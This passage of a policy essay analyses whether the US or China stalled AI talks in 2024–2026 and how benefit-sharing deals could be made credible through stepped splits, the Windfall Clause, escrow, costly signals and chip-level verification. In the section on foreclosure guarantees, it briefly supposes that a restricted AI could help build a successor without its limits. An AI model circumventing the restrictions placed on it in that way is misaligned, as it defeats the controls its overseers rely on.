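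| No authority to agree | Repeat prepared positions | More senior delegates, or a decision by the leaders |
| Deliberate stalling | Keep talking, but raise a new objection when an old one is met | Terms that allow for the expected growth, or a halt to that growth |

### Two offers that test for stalling

An adviser can learn more by offering a deal that allows for the leader's expected growth than by listening to explanations. In the two-year example, a leader that dislikes only the fixed split should accept the stepped split, which gives it 128 instead of the 113 it would get by stalling. If it accepts, the terms were the obstacle. If it refuses despite having no reason to doubt the follower's compliance, it either expects to grow more than the terms allow for or wants the larger lead for its own sake.

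The adviser can also propose a freeze, in which neither side improves its systems during the talks. If the fallbacks stay at their year-1 levels, a leader that delays for a year gets 40 and then 55, a total of 95, compared with 110 if it signs the fixed split today. A freeze removes the reward for waiting, so a staller should reject it, while a party that only needs time to consult its government should mind it much less.

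Rejecting a freeze is the weaker of the two signs. A leader that stopped improving its models could lose customers to other rivals, and might have no way to tell whether the follower had stopped too. If the talks failed, the leader would also have given up growth for nothing. A follower that expects to catch up has as much reason as the leader to reject a freeze.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. McGuire cites these talks as a mismatched meeting of technical experts and diplomats. Singer (2026) judges in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that they made no meaningful progress.

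The idea of trading "chips for safety" dates from this period. The United States would have eased its controls on advanced chips, and China would have promised stronger safety measures. This is the closest the two countries have come to discussing a benefit-sharing agreement, because the leader would have shared access to technology in return for something it wanted. Singer says the idea was rejected in 2024 and should be rejected again. A flat refusal isn't quite stalling, because a staller expects to make the trade later on better terms, while Singer opposes the trade itself.

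Part of the trouble in Geneva was probably that the Chinese delegates lacked authority. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), an article ChinaTechNews published, quotes Seth Center, who led the American team. He says China's "scripted" style of diplomacy doesn't suit a subject as new and changeable as AI. It is also hard for Americans to know whom to negotiate with, because several Chinese agencies oversee AI. But China chose its delegates, and a government that wanted to avoid commitments could have chosen the same ones.

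Presidents Biden and Xi made the declaration on human control of nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024. It required no inspections, so it is weak evidence of whether the two countries could agree on anything more demanding.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out that the Chinese and American governments went more than two years without another official AI dialogue. A new American administration took office during that time, and a change of administration can interrupt talks without anyone intending to delay them.

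### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart the dialogue. The clearest American statement linking the talks to the US lead in AI came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in an interview CNBC broadcast on 14 May, the day the summit began. According to Lawder, Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China in AI, and that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were leading. He expected the United States to put its own practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world".

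These remarks show that Bessent saw the lead as a source of bargaining power, but not that he wanted to put off a deal until the lead grew. In the same interview he said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. He was saying that the existing lead was enough to start, whereas someone who was stalling would say that the United States should wait.

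American chip policy that week also fits poorly with deliberate stalling. Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, its second most powerful chip. A government stalling while its lead grew would have little reason to allow these sales. Bessent said he knew nothing of the approvals, which were a matter for the Commerce Department, so they may show only that the American government had no single plan.

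The summit itself produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026).

### The working group that didn't meet

American officials hoped to hold at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi visited the United States on 24 September. Their priority was a joint working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that, after many delays, the two sides squeezed AI into a trade meeting between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng.

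The United States' request that the other side send people who can make a deal is some of the best evidence that it wasn't stalling. A government that wants to avoid a deal has no reason to insist on this. A general call for dialogue would be weak evidence, because a government that is stalling loses nothing by talking.

The two governments wanted different things from the talks. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says the American agenda was to keep powerful models away from non-state groups and monitor cyberattacks that use AI. The United States had also suggested that AI companies in both countries police themselves and share information about attacks.

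China's conditions appeared in a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The post said that the talks should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and that the United States should show that any rules applied to its own companies by investigating companies such as Anthropic and subjecting them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress also mentions a Chinese proposal for joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This proposal went further than the American idea of letting companies police themselves, so it is hard to reconcile with the view that China only wanted to delay.

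*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports a warning from the same account that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. If Chinese officials believe this, they may expect an agreement to keep China in second place. Their objection would then resemble that of a leader whose lead is growing and who opposes a fixed split, since both dislike terms that ignore their future progress.

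Relations also worsened just before the summit. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese companies of systematically extracting data from American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry called this standard practice and threatened to retaliate against any penalties. Two days later, Anthropic said that users from China's armed forces had entered weapons plans into Claude. A quarrel like this can delay talks even if neither side expects to gain from the delay.

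Both governments then reacted to Amodei's call for a slowdown, a proposal similar to a freeze. Trump rejected it because the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. Chinese state media called it a ploy to delay China's development. On 8 September, Bessent had already ruled out a pause for a different reason: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Trump's reason fits a leader that values a growing lead. Bessent's reason is doubt about compliance, and the Center for American Progress notes that Chinese cooperation might change his answer. The Chinese reaction fits a follower that hopes to catch up. But Amodei runs a company and also wanted to block sales of chipmaking equipment to China, so China was not responding to an even-handed offer from the American government. The real test would be to propose a mutual freeze for the length of the talks, and neither government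 has publicly done so.

### Washington, September 2026

When Xi's visit ended, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House's fact sheet also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November and that both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

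The fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The United States had at least suggested a threshold by proposing an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote publicly that the United States was committed to dialogue but would not let it "drift toward global governance". This is a reason to refuse some agreements at any time. A leading country that expected better terms next year would have no need to rule them out for good.

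### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls. Bessent said afterwards that competition between the two countries would not affect their agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

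According to AsiaOne, Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips because they were trying to build their own, and that they were "probably many years behind". The Chinese government's preference for domestic chips implies a more optimistic view of the industry. If each side believes its own forecast, their disagreement is the kind that causes delay in Yildiz's model. The chips that Huawei plans to sell from 2027 should show whose forecast was closer.

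Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether either side was stalling

The case that the United States was stalling rests on officials' statements about the lead and on the new chip controls. Bessent treated the lead as the reason for the talks, and Trump wanted to keep it. McGuire advised widening the lead before bargaining, which shows that the strategy has supporters, but he had left government by then. However, the United States asked for negotiators with authority, proposed an alert system and agreed to a channel while its lead was only a few months. Officials can also want a larger lead for military or commercial reasons unrelated to the talks, and the chip controls began in 2022, before any talks.

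*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that China has long resisted bilateral negotiations with the United States in areas where it believes it is behind, and that it has often asked for looser chip controls as a condition for discussing AI. An adviser to the Chinese government told the article's reporters that this condition may no longer be necessary, because Chinese companies have released a series of impressive models since April. This behavior is consistent with China having waited for a stronger position before negotiating.

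But other explanations fit too. The same article says that Chinese leaders are finding the risk of uncontrolled AI harder to ignore, which would make them more willing to talk regardless of their bargaining position. An article in China-US Focus says that, from the Chinese perspective, formal cooperation on sensitive technology often seems to carry more risk than benefit when distrust is this deep. A government with that view would avoid commitments even if it never expected to catch up. China has also sought more unofficial meetings between academics and retired officials. Some participants think these meetings prepare the way for formal talks, although American officials suspect that China uses them for spying.

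Bessent said China wanted to talk because the United States was ahead. Chinese state media and commentators, according to Asia Times, said the United States wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the advantage. These statements are partly for domestic audiences, but they suggest that each side thinks its position will improve with time, or wants others to think so.

Doubt about compliance and intentions fits more of the events than any other explanation. In more than two years, the two countries have agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a channel and human involvement in military decisions. None of these requires inspections or limits how good either side's AI can become. This is only moderate evidence, because governments that wanted just a hotline would have agreed to the same things.

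Some evidence, mainly public statements, supports mutual optimism as a cause of delay. Lack of authority helps explain Geneva and perhaps the working group that never met, but it can't explain why three meetings between the presidents in 2026 produced so little detail. Private information is the hardest explanation to judge because, although both sides hide their best models, they have exchanged too few specific offers to show whether the terms are moving.

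The evidence that the United States has deliberately stalled is weak. The evidence for China is somewhat stronger, at least until 2026, but depends heavily on one article. Because no benefit-sharing agreement is on offer, an adviser should treat the two governments' record as a guide to how they would behave in such a negotiation, not as proof that either has already stalled.

### Documents that would settle the question

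Internal papers would be much better evidence than public statements. Dulles's 1955 memo is why historians can argue that the United States held out from a position of strength in the 1950s. For the AI talks, the most useful American documents would be the instructions to Bessent's delegation and any memo that compares signing now with signing later. They would be evidence of deliberate stalling only if they used a forecast of the lead as a reason to delay, as Dulles did.

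The Chinese delegates' instructions would show whether they had authority to agree to anything, and whether their superiors had withheld it on purpose. Internal assessments of when Chinese chips and models will catch up would matter if officials used them to decide when to talk.

The letters about the working group could show which government postponed each meeting and what reason it gave. If one side's reasons kept changing as the other addressed each one, that would point to stalling. Drafts of the September agreement would show who wanted a definition of an incident and who, if anyone, removed it.

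Governments usually keep such papers secret for decades, but some useful documents could appear much sooner. If the two sides publish rules for the incident channel, those rules will show whether they can agree on anything that requires them to disclose information. A written proposal for joint testing, with a reply, would be even more useful because it would show whether the side that refused had objected to the inspections, asked for more time, or mentioned neither.

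## Writing terms that make signing now better than waiting

A follower that suspects the leader is stalling can look for proof or propose terms that leave the leader nothing to gain by stalling. In the two-year example, stalling for a year gives the leader 113 and the follower 57. Any binding division of the 200 that gives the leader between 113 and 143 is therefore at least as good for both as waiting.

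### Four terms tested on the example

The table shows what the leader and the follower would get under four possible terms, depending on whether each term holds once the leader has grown stronger.

| Term | If it holds | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped split | 128 and 72 | 128 and 72 |
| Fixed split, with the leader's extra 18 paid up front | 128 and 72 | 146 and 54 |
| Later deals divided by year-1 fallbacks | 110 and 90 | 113 and 57 |
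| Freeze on the lead during talks | 110 and 90 | 113 and 57 |

The leader can't improve on the stepped split by reopening the deal, because new talks in year 2 would give it the same 73. But the split relies on a forecast of how the fallbacks will change. If they stayed at 40 and 30, the follower would receive only 27 in year 2 and could get 30 by leaving.

Two sides that disagree about the future can tie the year-2 shares to the fallbacks they measure that year. Suppose the leader expects fallbacks of 66 and 20, while the follower expects both to be 40. Under this indexed split, the leader expects 55 + 73 = 128 and the follower expects 45 + 50 = 95. Each expects less from waiting (113 and 80), so both should sign. The follower would reject the stepped split, from which it expects only 72. However, each side can still raise its indexed share by changing the gap, so the race continues after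 they sign. They also need a measure that neither side can easily manipulate, which rules out most public benchmarks.

Paying the leader its extra 18 up front would give it 73 in year 1 and 55 in year 2. But if the leader can reopen the deal, it will use its fallback of 66 to get 73 again. The follower then ends with 54, less than the 57 it gets from delay, so it should refuse to pay more than 15 in advance. The follower could instead give the 18 to a third party, which would pay the leader at the end of year 2 if the leader had kept the deal and return the money if it hadn't. The leader would gain nothing by reopening the deal, because it would already get 73 in year 2.

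The follower could also announce that it will insist on splitting any later deal 55 to 45, based on the year-1 fallbacks. A leader that believed this would expect 40 + 66 = 106 from waiting, because in year 2 it would prefer its fallback of 66 to 55. It would therefore sign the fixed split for 110. But in year 2 the follower would get 20 without a deal and 27 on the leader's terms, so it would accept those terms. The leader can foresee this, so it stalls.

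The announcement would work better if the follower had also promised to pay an outsider should it ever sign for less than 45. That payment would come out of the year-2 surplus, so the leader would bear half of it. If the payment were above 6, the leader would get less than 110 from stalling. However, the outsider must be unwilling to waive the payment, and few governments would accept such a penalty.

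A freeze during the talks cuts the leader's total from stalling to 95 and raises the follower's to 75. This moves 18 from the leader to the follower, so the leader won't accept the freeze without payment. If the talks will last a year anyway, no payment can make the freeze worthwhile for both. Both can gain only if the freeze leads them to sign sooner. If it leads them to sign the fixed split at once, any payment to the leader between 3 and 33 makes both at least as well off as stalling, and a payment of 18 gives them the same totals as the stepped split.

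A stepped split achieves this without anyone having to check whether the leader has stopped improving its systems. A freeze requires that check, so it is worth the extra trouble mainly when the follower fears the leader's growth itself and might try to stop it.

### How large a penalty a promise needs

The stepped split is credible because it gives the leader at least as much in year 2 as it would get by leaving. A follower with leverage today may want more than the 34 that the leader's fallback leaves for it in year 2. The leader will keep a larger promise only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than the amount promised above 34. A promise of 36 needs a penalty above 2, and the 45 in the fixed split needs one above 11.

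The necessary penalty grows as the leader's fallback improves. If the fallback rose to 90 instead of 66, the promise of 36 would need a penalty above 26.

### The Windfall Clause

One way to bind an AI company is to get its promise before it becomes rich, as the Windfall Clause would do. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, limited the donations to profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough could produce them. In the full report, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, describe a commitment that companies make voluntarily but that then binds them. The preliminary scale works like an income tax:

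| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

For example, a company that made $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world economy might produce $268 trillion, would donate $488 billion, or about a tenth of that profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that company directors in the United States could promise to give away so much without breaching their duty to act in the company's interests, because courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. If a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of making such profits, the promise would have had an expected cost of about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Stock options work the same way. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005 that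 looked reasonable at the time, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them.

This legal argument weakens as a company gets closer to success. If the chance of the same profits were 20%, the expected cost would be about $13 billion, which directors would find much harder to defend as a donation. A company that waits until it is clearly winning may therefore lose both its reason to promise and its legal justification for doing so.

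Companies might sign because the Clause makes the race safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a race in which companies can develop AI faster by taking less care. The winner's level of safety, s, is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a loser, so e measures how much worse it is to lose. If the companies know each other's capabilities and the gap between the top two is Δ, the winner chooses

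s = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1. If the winner must donate a share τ of the prize, losing becomes less painful, and e falls to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

Here d measures how little the companies value the donations, from 0 if they value them as much as their own profits to 1 if they consider them worthless.

Suppose e is 0.8, Δ is 0.4, and the Clause commits two companies to donating half the prize to causes with a d of 0.2. Without the Clause, the winner's safety is 50%, so the leader's expected payoff is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.1. With the Clause, safety rises to 90%, the leader's payoff to 0.81 and the follower's to 0.45, so the leader does better even though it gives away half the prize.

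Bova and colleagues find that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. In this example, though, the leader would be better off without the Clause if the gap were above 0.72, because it could then be safe enough without sharing. A leader that stalls until its lead passes that point has no selfish reason to sign. The model also assumes that the winner pays, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

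Even a company without such power might be hard to hold to its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about contractual loopholes and creative accounting. The legal critique *the windfall clause has a remedies problem* argues that courts lack a satisfactory remedy if a company breaks the contract. The related post *England & Wales & Windfalls* adds that differences between English law and the law of Delaware, where many American companies are registered, could make the Clause hard to enforce in the United Kingdom.

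No major AI company appears to have adopted the Windfall Clause. In *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, AABoyles (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether one would by 2025, and the question resolved "No".

The closest thing since then is Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund, plus another 2% for every 50% rise in its value (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The donation would therefore grow with the company's success, as under the Clause, but the board can decline to make the additional contributions. Anthropic also owns the fund. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the first contribution was worth about $74 billion on 23 November and that Anthropic had announced no timetable for distributing it. The founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, but those pledges are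 not legally binding.

OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) points out that neither company has settled how its plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries. A follower country should not count on payment from either plan. To enforce a promise, it would need a contract in its own name and assets that a court could seize.

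### Costly signals, closed options and escrow

A government is harder to bind than a company, because it can change its own laws and ignore foreign courts. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. A promise to share income is different, but a follower has the same reason to doubt it.

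The United States could use costly signals, which are expensive actions that reveal its intentions or change its incentives. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds by when the leader pays:

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Effect on a leader that wants to break its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Deters it if the cost is larger than the gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | None |
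| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | None |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | Deters it if the cost is larger than the gain |

Suppose a leader would gain 500 by breaking its promise. After spending 50 to show good intentions, it would end up with 450 by breaking the promise or −50 by keeping it. The difference is still 500, so the spending has not changed its incentives. An aggressive leader would spend 50 to keep its rivals calm until it was strong enough to ignore them. A deposit that the leader loses only if it breaks the promise does change its incentives, but the deposit must be worth more than 500 to deter it.

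Patell and Guest call the main difficulty the power shift problem. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and more powerful. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States benefited. Other governments' refusal to cooperate would also be a weaker penalty, as Fearon noted of shifts in power generally. Leaders may also change, or want different things once they have more power, so even a sincere promise may not last.

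This difficulty is smaller for a benefit-sharing agreement while the lead is modest. In the two-year example, a penalty above 2 was enough to support a promise of 36, and an ordinary trade sanction might impose a penalty that large. As the leader approaches dominance, the required penalty may become larger than anything the follower can impose.

A leader could instead make itself unable to break the promise. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. For example, the leader might build AI systems that can't design certain weapons, or that refuse to help attack another country. The rival would have to believe that these systems work as described and that the leader has no secret systems without the same limits. Developers can't yet make models refuse requests reliably. An AI that won't design a weapon might still make a scientific discovery that leads to one, or help build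 a successor without the same restrictions.

Patell and Guest's more ordinary measures include appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more control over the use of force. One bill would have covered only combat operations expected to last more than a week, so it might not have covered an AI-enabled first strike, which could be over much sooner.

Escrow is one example of a reducible cost. The leading state deposits something valuable with a third party and forfeits it if it breaks its promise. But if the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, the state can break its promise the next day without forfeiting it. A small deposit may not deter the state from breaking its promise, and its legislature may refuse to approve a large one. A dominant state might also take the deposit back by force.

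One partial answer is to house some of the leader's AI chips in a country it doesn't control, as a deposit that the host could seize or destroy if the leader broke the agreement. The leader could keep using the chips remotely, so the deposit could last indefinitely. In the two-year example, chips worth 12 to the leader would be enough to support the fixed split, because it would gain only 11 by leaving. With a fallback of 90, it would gain 35, so the deposit would have to be larger. Patell and Guest suggest increasing deposits as the leader's economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts.

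The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offers a model for automatic penalties. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to continue sanctions relief. Similarly, a missed payment under a benefit-sharing agreement could end the leader's access to the follower's market or rare earths unless both sides agreed to continue it. An automatic penalty is harder to block, but a mistaken accusation could do a lot of damage.

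Patell and Guest think restraint is hardest to demonstrate when a rival is sure that the United States will become dominant and that it wants to abuse its power. A rival that doubts either, or expects to catch up eventually, needs less reassurance. Measures to demonstrate restraint only have to make waiting look safer than attacking. A follower deciding whether to accept smaller payments now should apply a stricter test, because it needs the later payments to arrive.

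### Using chips to check or enforce a deal

A freeze depends on each side knowing what the other's computers are doing. *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes solving this problem by adding a second processor to each AI chip and protecting both inside a tamper-resistant enclosure.

This guarantee processor could verify a deal by producing evidence of how the chip was used, such as proof that it had not taken part in a training run above an agreed size. It could enforce the deal by blocking prohibited work on the chip. With verification alone, the other side still has to respond to a violation. Enforcement is more useful against a leader that might soon be strong enough to ignore that response, provided the leader can't remove the controls or build chips without them.

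Both sides would first have to trust the design. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening encryption standards, and China would have similar worries about an American chip. The two countries could design the processor together and justify each choice, or each could supply a processor for a device that locks if the processors' outputs differ. The second method would still need an enclosure that both trusted. Engineers know less about proving that a physical enclosure is secure than about checking software, so the enclosure may be the hardest part to design.

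The factories would need inspectors too. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. Inspectors would then have a 63% chance of testing at least one compromised device if someone slipped in 1,000, but under 10% if someone slipped in 100. Sampling offers some protection against a secret training run, which would need many chips, but one compromised device might be enough to steal a model.

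Countries also own many AI chips that lack these controls, and would have to register or monitor those chips. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the necessary technology could take several years to develop, so a negotiator can't rely on it for a deal this year.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving human inspectors continuing physical access to chips while engineers develop tamper-resistant controls. The draft would ban clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. It would also restrict some research, because better algorithms can improve AI without larger training runs. Inspectors would find it much harder to verify that researchers had stopped improving algorithms than to count chips, which is a problem for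 any freeze.

### Benefits that a leader can take back

Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall*, the best-known account of benefit sharing as a bargaining tool, considers what the United States could offer other countries in return for commitments on AI. The United States might pay countries to join a coalition with common safety rules. It might also offer a rival defensive AI systems if the rival stops dangerous development and does not undermine the American lead, so that American developers could slow down for safety work.

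Justen distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing, which substantially strengthens the recipient relative to the provider. Money and monitored access to a model are usually benefits. Model weights, offensive weapons and a veto over how the leader uses its best systems are forms of power. The boundary isn't sharp, because a very large payment that the leader can't take back also makes the recipient stronger.

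A leader could adjust its offer by providing a model one to three generations old, one that does only medical work, or a slower version of its best model. It could also supply computing power that runs existing models but can't train new ones. The follower needs stronger guarantees for benefits that are easier to withdraw, such as hosted access. Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, because the United States could later withdraw them and leave China with little in return.

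For near-term agreements, Justen recommends ways to make promises more believable. The United States could build a record of keeping smaller promises, accept inspections, ratify treaties and agree in advance on penalties, such as forfeiting money held in escrow. The two sides could also begin with small, reversible steps. For example, China might stop a project without dismantling it, so that it could restart the project if the United States broke the deal.

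The two-year example shows why reversibility matters. If the leader reopens the deal in year 2, a follower with a fallback of 20 gets 27. If the follower had dismantled its AI programme and its fallback had fallen to zero, the surplus would be 34 and the follower would get half of it, or 17. A follower that gives up its programme therefore needs 10 more in year 2 to make up for its weaker position.

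Justen acknowledges that these methods may all fail if the leader approaches a decisive strategic advantage, and doesn't solve that problem. Near-term promises still help if they give the follower valuable benefits before that point, but they can't guarantee a share of everything the leader will ever earn. Another risk is that if the United States offers to pay countries to slow down, some will speed up first so that they have more to sell. Basing payments on each country's position before the offer would reduce this incentive.

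### An order of work for the negotiator

The negotiator should first account for the leader's growth. That means estimating what each side would have without a deal in every year the proposed deal covers, working out what each would get by waiting, and drafting a split that changes in steps over time and gives both sides more than waiting would. If the two sides can't agree on a forecast, they should choose an index and decide who will measure it. If they argue about inspections first, they could waste months on a deal the leader never had a reason to sign.

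Next, the negotiator should schedule the payments so that neither side has to rely on the other's gratitude. The leader should receive the rewards for its expected growth late, when it would otherwise be tempted to leave. The follower should receive as much as possible early, in forms it can keep, such as cash or trained engineers. If the follower still needs larger later payments than the leader would willingly make, the negotiator should calculate the penalty needed to make the leader pay and find a third party to hold a deposit at least that large.

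Negotiators should settle the terms before verification, because the terms determine what someone has to check. A bank can confirm a payment, and a customer can tell whether a hosted model works. A limit on training needs inspectors, and a complete freeze needs much more. So negotiators should begin with terms that existing methods can check, and make any later limits on training conditional on successful tests of chip controls.

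Once the first payments have arrived and the inspections work, the two sides can widen the deal to include more technology or more countries. This can also make the leader's promises easier to believe. If widening the deal raised the year-2 total from 100 to 120 but left the leader's fallback at 66, the most the follower could count on without any penalty would rise from 34 to 54.
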